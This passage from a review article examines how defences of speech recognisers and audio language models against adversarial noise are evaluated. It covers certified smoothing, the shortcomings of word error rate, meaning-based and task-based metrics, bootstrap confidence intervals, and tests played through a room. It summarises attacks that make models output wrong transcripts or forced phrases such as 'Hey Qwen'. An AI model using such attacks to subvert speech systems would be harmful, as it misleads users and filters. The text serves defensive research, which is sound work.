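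Park and colleagues also show why a radius is hard to interpret on its own. With the same smoothing noise, the two collections had the same median radius, 0.007996, but it corresponded to 84 dB for one and 91 dB for the other because the clips differed in energy. That radius is also the largest that can be proved with 10,000 runs at their confidence level (own calculation), so it depends on the number of runs as well as on the model. In their review of earlier work, they cite the 2021 proposition as the example for speech recognition.

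*Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing* (Shamsaie and Modarressi, September 2026) certifies models that listen and reply in speech. It adds the smoothing noise to the model's internal description of the sound and certifies the meaning of the reply, not a WER. The certificate, which the paper calls "a guaranteed floor", covers noise up to about 26 dB below the level at which it would become audible over the speech. The attacks it tested were all louder, ranging from 20 dB below that level up to the level itself.

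In that paper, the guarantee and the good test results also belong to different versions of the system. The certified version combines 1,000 noisy runs for each decision. The version meant for actual use runs once without smoothing, and it cut the success rate of attacks that force a chosen reply from 91.7% to 8.3%. The guarantee doesn't cover this result, so a stronger attack could overturn it.

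*What Was That Again?* applies a check inspired by certification to speech recognition, looking for unreliable transcripts when nobody knows the correct text. The check could warn a user about an attacked recording, but it doesn't limit how high an attack within a given noise budget can push the WER. None of these papers provides such a limit for transcripts anywhere near 27 dB, where defences are compared. A limit based on added noise also wouldn't help much against the resynthesised speech in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, which can differ from the original waveform by far more than any of these radii.

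## What word error rate and small samples leave out

Suppose someone tells a voice assistant to "turn off the oven now". The transcripts "turn on the oven now" and "turn off that oven now" each have one wrong word in five, so both have a WER of 20%, but only the first reverses the meaning. Anyone who ranks defences by WER assumes that such differences roughly average out, so that fewer word errors mean less harm. They also assume that the test recordings resemble the speech the recogniser will have to transcribe.

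The more harmful of two transcripts can have the lower WER. In an example from *SMART* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the speaker in a recorded talk said "you have not changed the story" as part of a 12-word sentence. One recogniser dropped the "not", for a WER of 8.3%. Another kept it but added "Uh, well" at the start, for a WER of 16.7%.

### Blank transcripts and false ones

Transcripts with the same WER can also differ in how easily a user notices the failure. *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* describes attacks on Qwen2-Audio, a language model that accepts speech. The model transcribed one clean clip as "A man on the well", but under attack its output was "Easier said than done". If the first transcript is correct, the second has a WER of 100%, as would an empty one (own calculation).

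Someone who gets an empty transcript knows that the recogniser failed and can repeat the sentence or play the recording, but they would have no reason to doubt a false transcript such as "Easier said than done". A false transcript is therefore usually worse than an empty one in a medical note or a court record. An uploader trying to get past a moderation filter may also prefer a false transcript, since a platform could send all blank ones to a human reviewer.

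*Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* (Atwany, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) measured how often recognisers produce text with no basis in the speech. A language model, GPT-4o mini, compared the correct and recognised texts and classified the error. For Whisper large-v3, the WER was almost the same on attacked recordings (33.3%) as on speech recorded in homes (32.4%). But GPT-4o mini found invented text in the transcripts of 49.8% of the attacked recordings and 15.8% of the home recordings.

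These rates don't measure how often a reader would be fooled. Under the same attack, the judge found invented text in 96.5% and 100% of the transcripts from two CTC models, which usually produce fragments rather than fluent sentences. It therefore seems to have applied the label to almost any text unrelated to the speech. Its labels matched a human annotator's 60% of the time, compared with 71% agreement between two humans. Even so, a threefold difference at equal WER is too large to dismiss as label noise.

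### Scoring the meaning

Gu and colleagues try to count only the errors that matter. Their program aligns the two texts and divides them into short segments. For each segment that differs, a language model answers a fixed set of questions about the change in meaning, with the ten sentences before and after as context. Fixed rules then turn the answers into a label, "consequential" or "inconsequential". The resulting rate is

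$$\text{consequential error rate}=\frac{\text{word errors in consequential segments}}{\text{words in the reference transcript}}$$

It uses the same edits and the same denominator as WER, so it can never be higher. The researchers tested seven recognisers on English talks and on Mandarin lessons, counting each Chinese character as a word. The results for four of them were as follows (the last column is an own calculation):

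| Recogniser | All errors | Consequential errors | Share consequential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper v3 | 24.41% | 16.05% | 66% |
| Qwen3-ASR | 12.97% | 6.08% | 47% |
| Qwen3-ASR-Filetrans | 9.64% | 3.60% | 37% |
| Doubao Filetrans | 11.13% | 3.42% | 31% |

The last two recognisers in the table change order depending on the measure. They differ only slightly in consequential errors, though, and the share of errors that are consequential varies much more across the whole table.

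Five people also labelled 600 of the differing segments. The program found 83% of the segments that most of them considered consequential, and they had also flagged 86% of the segments it flagged. When the researchers replaced the program's language model with each of three others, the number of flagged segments ranged from 84% to 125% of the human count (own calculation). Two papers that use different language models as judges could therefore report quite different rates for the same transcripts.

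Jiang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-Like Interactive Speech Recognition with Agentic Correction and Semantic Evaluation*, score whole sentences instead of counting word errors. A language model judges whether the transcript keeps the speaker's intention and the important names. Because the order of the two texts can influence its judgement, the model compares them in both orders, and the transcript passes only if the model finds them equivalent both times. It does this three times, and the majority result is used. "Um, let's maybe just open the window?" can pass after losing three of its seven words, a WER of 42.9%, while a sentence with only a software name garbled fails at a WER of 16.7%.

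Counting the sentences that contain any error treats one wrong name the same as a completely ruined sentence. Once a denial-of-service attack has damaged nearly every sentence, this count can hardly separate a poor defence from a useless one, though word error rate still can.

### Agreement with human readers

Two studies from 2026 compared WER with people's preferences. In *Rethinking Human-Aligned Evaluation*, Sharma, Baneras-Roux and colleagues (2026) showed annotators a correct English text and two transcripts of it, and asked which transcript was better. The annotators were unanimous on slightly under half of the comparisons. On those, WER matched their choice 75% of the time and CER 86%.

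*Evaluation of Automatic Speech Recognition Using Generative Large Language Models* (Bañeras-Roux, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) did the same with French. When readers unanimously preferred one of two transcripts, WER agreed with them in 63% of cases, CER in 77%, and the best language models in 92% to 94%. The two transcripts had the same WER in 23% of cases, so WER favoured the one readers rejected only about 14% of the time (own calculation). Much of its apparent disagreement with readers therefore came from ties, which occur because WER is too coarse to separate some short sentences. This matters less when WER is averaged over hundreds of recordings.

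Some evidence suggests that averages do better. *WAXAL* (2026) reports results for one recogniser in 19 African languages, with a language model scoring how much of the meaning each transcript kept. Languages with low WERs, such as Wolaytta and Shona, also had the highest meaning scores. However, the 19 languages differ greatly in difficulty, and two competing defences may be much closer in performance. All three studies used ordinary recognition errors, so they don't show how well WER matches readers' judgements of attacked transcripts.

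### Armory's entailment measure

Armory's *Scenarios* lists an attack whose goal is a transcript that means the opposite of what the speaker said but has few wrong words. WER is particularly bad at detecting this, so Armory's *Measurement Overview* includes an entailment metric, which classifies each pair of texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Two texts contradict each other if they cannot both be true, and any other pair is neutral.

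To test this, Armory's developers changed a few key words in each correct transcript, for example turning "he is a good person" into "he is a bad person". They then used PGD to make DeepSpeech2 output the altered phrase. The second and third columns below give the percentages of 100 recordings in the entailment, contradiction and neutral classes. The last two columns give WERs from separate tests, with untargeted PGD and with PGD aimed at a random phrase. Each cell in those two columns gives the WER without a defence, then with Armory's baseline defence, MP3 compression.

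| Noise | Classes, no defence | Classes, MP3 | WER, untargeted | WER, random phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 / 5 / 0 | 93 / 7 / 0 | 10% / 13% | 11% / 15% |
| 40 dB | 43 / 53 / 4 | 66 / 34 / 0 | 33% / 36% | 88% / 84% |
| 30 dB | 4 / 95 / 1 | 19 / 79 / 2 | 46% / 50% | 102% / 99% |
| 20 dB | 1 / 98 / 1 | 2 / 96 / 2 | 46% / 53% | 103% / 101% |

The classes and the WERs come from different attacks and versions of the toolkit, so a row does not describe a single set of transcripts. Armory gives no WER for the contradiction attack. If the attack changed only "good" to "bad", the WER for that five-word sentence would be 20% (own calculation), well below the 46% that untargeted PGD caused, even though the sentence's meaning would be reversed.

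Whether MP3 compression helps also depends on the test. It made the WER slightly worse at every noise level under untargeted PGD, but against the contradiction attack at 40 dB, it raised the number of transcripts that kept their meaning from 43 to 66.

Contradiction is a poor measure of denial of service, because a transcript about something else should count as neutral. The share of transcripts that still entail the correct text is more useful. The contradiction label may also be unreliable. DeepSpeech2 got about a tenth of the words wrong without an attack, yet none of its clean transcripts counted as neutral and 5% counted as contradictions. Some of those contradictions were probably just garbled transcripts. Commands are also hard to label, since "turn off the oven now" is neither true nor false.

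### Scoring the task

If a transcript feeds another program, researchers can check whether that program still works by counting, for example, the commands a voice assistant carries out correctly or the banned words a filter finds. *SoundBreak* uses a measure of this kind for questions about videos. It counts the questions a model answered correctly on clean audio but incorrectly under attack, so questions the model already got wrong do not count as damage.

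Converting a WER into a task result takes more information than the WER contains. Suppose a filter looks for one word, which the speaker says $k$ times, and each occurrence has a chance $w$ of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the filter finds the word with probability

$$1-w^k$$

If $w$ is roughly equal to the average attacked WER, it is 27.8% for TransferBreaker and 92.6% for plain fine-tuning. When the speaker says a word once, the filter would then find it in 72% of recordings with TransferBreaker and 7% with plain fine-tuning. When the speaker says it three times, the figures would be 98% and 21%. But if the attack tends to ruin some recordings completely and leave others alone, repetition helps much less, and in the extreme case the figures would stay at 72% and 7% (own calculation). For a word said three times, a WER of 27.8% could therefore mean that the filter misses one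 recording in 50 or more than one in four.

Gu and colleagues object that a task measure covers only the information the task needs. For example, a test of whether the assistant chose the right appliance and action would miss an error in the time. Task results are also hard to transfer. A defence that protects one list of banned words may do worse on another, and a platform may not want to publish its list.

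### The case for keeping word error rate

*Generative vs. Encoder Large Language Models for ASR Evaluation* (2026) says that WER is the standard measure because it is simple and reproducible. Two people who prepare the same transcripts in the same way will get the same WER, even ten years apart. A language model used as a judge may change or disappear, and the flagged segments in Gu and colleagues' test show how much the choice of judge can matter. WER also lets researchers compare a new defence with results from 2021, at least where the test conditions match.

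Differences in how much errors matter are less likely to change a ranking when the gap in WER is large. Standard adversarial training had an average WER of 42.8% under attack, about 1.5 times TransferBreaker's. The two would have equal numbers of consequential errors only if the share of errors that matter were about 1.5 times as high with TransferBreaker. This is possible, since the highest share among the seven recognisers that Gu and colleagues tested was 2.1 times the lowest (own calculation). It seems unlikely, though, because those recognisers were mostly unrelated, while both defences start from the same public models.

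The clean WERs of the same two defences were 20.3% and 18.9%, so a 7% difference in the share of consequential errors would cancel TransferBreaker's advantage. WER is therefore adequate for comparing defences when the gap is large, but a second measure is needed when it is small. If researchers publish their transcripts, others can apply such a measure later.

### Why 100 recordings are fewer than they seem

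Small differences in word error rate can also be due to chance. The two 2021 studies of defences each used 100 recordings, and Olivier and Raj used 75 for their untargeted attacks on Whisper in 2022. Nafez and colleagues used about four hours of speech per language in 2026, but gave no error bars.

One hundred recordings of about 20 words each contain about 2,000 words. If every word were an independent trial, a WER of 50% would have a standard error of 1.1 percentage points. The standard error is the typical distance between a measured figure and the one that an unlimited supply of similar recordings would give. But errors cluster, because an attack may succeed on one recording and fail on the next, and a decoder that has written one wrong word is more likely to write another. If each recording were transcribed either perfectly or completely wrong, there would be only 100 independent trials,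 and the standard error would be 5 points (own calculation). The standard error of real results lies between these two figures, or above 5 points if some transcripts run on far past the end of the speech.

In the attack on Qwen2-Audio, WER varied widely between clips. With noise of up to 0.1 in amplitude, it averaged 55%, measured against the model's own transcripts of the clean audio, with a standard deviation of 169 points across 2,000 clips. The standard error was therefore about 4 points, but would have been about 17 with only 100 clips (own calculation).

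Recordings by the same speaker also tend to resemble each other. LibriSpeech's clean test set has 2,620 recordings by 40 speakers, or about 65 each. Both 2021 studies used the first 100. If the recordings were in speaker order, those 100 may have come from only two or three people.

### Resampling and paired comparison

Researchers can estimate the uncertainty from the test results using a method called the bootstrap. They draw recordings at random from the test set, returning each one before the next draw, until the new set is as large as the original. Some recordings appear more than once and others not at all. They calculate the WER of the new set and repeat the process perhaps 1,000 times. The range that contains the middle 95% of the results is a 95% confidence interval. If they repeated the study many times with new recordings, about 95% of the intervals should contain the true WER.

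To compare two defences, the researchers should use the same draws for both. If recording $i$ has $N_i$ words and $e_i^A$ or $e_i^B$ errors, each draw gives one difference:

$$\Delta=\frac{\sum_i\left(e_i^B-e_i^A\right)}{\sum_i N_i}$$

A small example shows why this matters. Two defences face attacks on the same six recordings of ten words each (all figures in this example are own calculations):

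| Recording | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors with A | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| Errors with B | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 9 | 10 | 32 |
| Difference | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 8 |

The WER is 40.0% with A and 53.3% with B, so A is 13.3 points better. For example, in a draw of recordings 1, 1, 3, 4, 5 and 5, A has 23 errors and B has 30, a WER difference of 11.7 points. Over all possible draws, the middle 95% of the differences run from 10.0 to 16.7 points, so A's lead looks real.

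Looking at the two WERs separately would give a very different impression. The intervals are roughly 17% to 63% for A and 29% to 78% for B, which overlap heavily. They are wide because recordings 5 and 6 are hard for both defences, and a draw may contain several copies of them or none. In the paired comparison, this shared difficulty cancels out. If the researchers had tested B on six other recordings with the same spread, the interval for the difference would run from about −20 to 47 points, and they could not tell which defence was better. (Six recordings are too few for a real study, and the bootstrap tends to give intervals that are too narrow with so little data.)

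Pairing only requires the same speech. In a white-box test, the attacker computes different noise for each defence, and the comparison is still paired.

When recordings come in related groups, researchers should draw whole groups rather than single recordings. Liu and Peng (2019) simulated strongly related groups of 30 recordings in *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap*. Intervals from the ordinary method contained the true difference only 41% of the time, while drawing whole groups raised this to about 95%. On real meetings, the WERs of two recognisers differed by 1.80 points, with an ordinary interval of 1.67 to 1.94 points and a grouped interval of 1.51 to 2.09. If the data don't identify the speakers, researchers can first estimate the groups from the data, as *Modeling Dependent Structure for Utterances in ASR Evaluation* (2022) proposes.

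None of the attack studies gives enough detail for an outsider to run this calculation, but a rough estimate is possible. If the difference between two defences has a standard deviation of 30 points across recordings, then with 100 unrelated recordings the interval would extend about 6 points either side of the measured gap. That is twice the smallest gaps between the two 2021 defences whose results cross. Distinguishing a 3-point gap from zero would take nearly 400 recordings (own calculation).

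Four hours of Common Voice would contain about 2,700 clips averaging 5.3 seconds, which would narrow the interval to about 1 point either side. TransferBreaker's 20-point lead over standard adversarial training on Polish Whisper-medium is far outside that range, but the differences of about half a point when the attacker has full access are within it (own calculation).

These intervals cover only the choice of test recordings. A defence that involves training can also turn out better or worse by luck. Measuring that would require training it several times, which Nafez and colleagues considered too expensive, though error bars for the test recordings would have required no extra training. They did train each defence separately for twelve combinations of language and model, and TransferBreaker had the lower attacked WER every time. If the two defences were equally good and the results independent,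 the chance of this would be 1 in 4,096 (own calculation). The results are not fully independent, since combinations share languages or models, but luck in training is still an unlikely explanation.

### Other kinds of speech and other languages

A narrow confidence interval applies only to speech like that in the test. Most of the evidence comes from people reading aloud, either audiobooks or single sentences. In conversation, people interrupt each other, break off and speak less clearly. Atwany and colleagues measured how much this matters without an attack. The table compares Whisper large-v3 with HuBERT, a CTC model fine-tuned on LibriSpeech:

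| Speech | Whisper large-v3 | HuBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks (LibriSpeech) | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Court hearings | 18.8% | 30.2% |
| Medical consultations | 19.2% | 32.2% |
| Meetings | 23.4% | 44.4% |
| Homes | 32.4% | 58.5% |

Someone who tested only on audiobooks would conclude that the two were equally good. Defences could differ in the same way, and random smoothing, for example, might reduce accuracy more in a meeting, where the speech is already hard to follow, than on a clean audiobook. *Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2025) offers a broader test, with 114 scenarios that cover many kinds of disturbance.

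An average result over several languages depends on which ones the researchers include, more so for some attacks than for others. The damage from Olivier and Raj's attack on Whisper's language detector varied widely between languages. They also computed a single perturbation for use on any recording, and its effect varied much less, raising WER by 20 to 40 points in every language. With 100 sentences per language, the individual figures are also fairly uncertain.

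Nafez and colleagues' results are stronger in this respect, because TransferBreaker kept its lead in Polish, Portuguese and Arabic despite very different clean WERs. But all the speech in the main comparison came from Common Voice, so the comparison is better evidence of whether the lead holds in a new language than of whether it holds on a telephone call.

### From a file to a room

Nearly all of these tests add the noise to a digital file and leave out the distortions of a loudspeaker, a room and a microphone. The 2025 study of Qwen2-Audio tested both digital files and sound played through the air, but measured the two differently.

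For the digital test, the researchers computed noise on 100 clips and added it to 2,000 four-second clips from LibriSpeech. At an amplitude of up to 0.1, it raised the WER to 55%, compared with 21% for random noise of similar size. At 0.01, the WER was 28% with the computed noise and 21% with random noise. If the two kinds of noise had been tested on separate clips, the confidence interval for this 7-point gap would run from about 0 to 14 points (own calculation). A paired analysis might narrow it.

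For the room, they played 25 LibriSpeech recordings together with the noise through a laptop's loudspeaker and recorded the result on a phone. They ran the model four times on each recording, which gave 100 transcripts. These aren't 100 independent results, because each group of four came from the same recording. The researchers did not report a WER for this test. They gave examples, such as a sentence about Peter crouching in the front seat that became "Peter, look at the front of this dino", and they measured perplexity:

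$$\exp\left(-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log p_i\right)$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the $i$-th of the $n$ tokens it wrote. A perplexity of 1 means that the model was certain of every token. Average perplexity was 1 for clean speech, 3 with random noise and 14 with the computed noise. The computed noise made the model less certain of its output, but certainty doesn't determine whether the output is correct. These perplexities therefore can't be converted into a WER or compared with the digital 55%.

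The same study tested defences both on files and on sound recorded in the room, though only against a targeted attack that made the model output "Hey Qwen". The researchers did not adapt the attack to these defences. The table gives its success rate:

| Defence | Digital file | Recorded in the room |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Changing the sample rate by a factor of 0.8 | 100% | 0% |
| Full noise reduction | 70% | 0% |
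| EnCodec compression at 24 kbps | 50% | 0% |

On the digital file, changing the sample rate was useless, and EnCodec, a neural audio compressor, was the best of the three defences. In the room, all three stopped the attack completely. These results come from noise computed for a single phrase, so they are weak evidence of how well the defences work in general, but they show that a ranking measured on files may not hold in a room.
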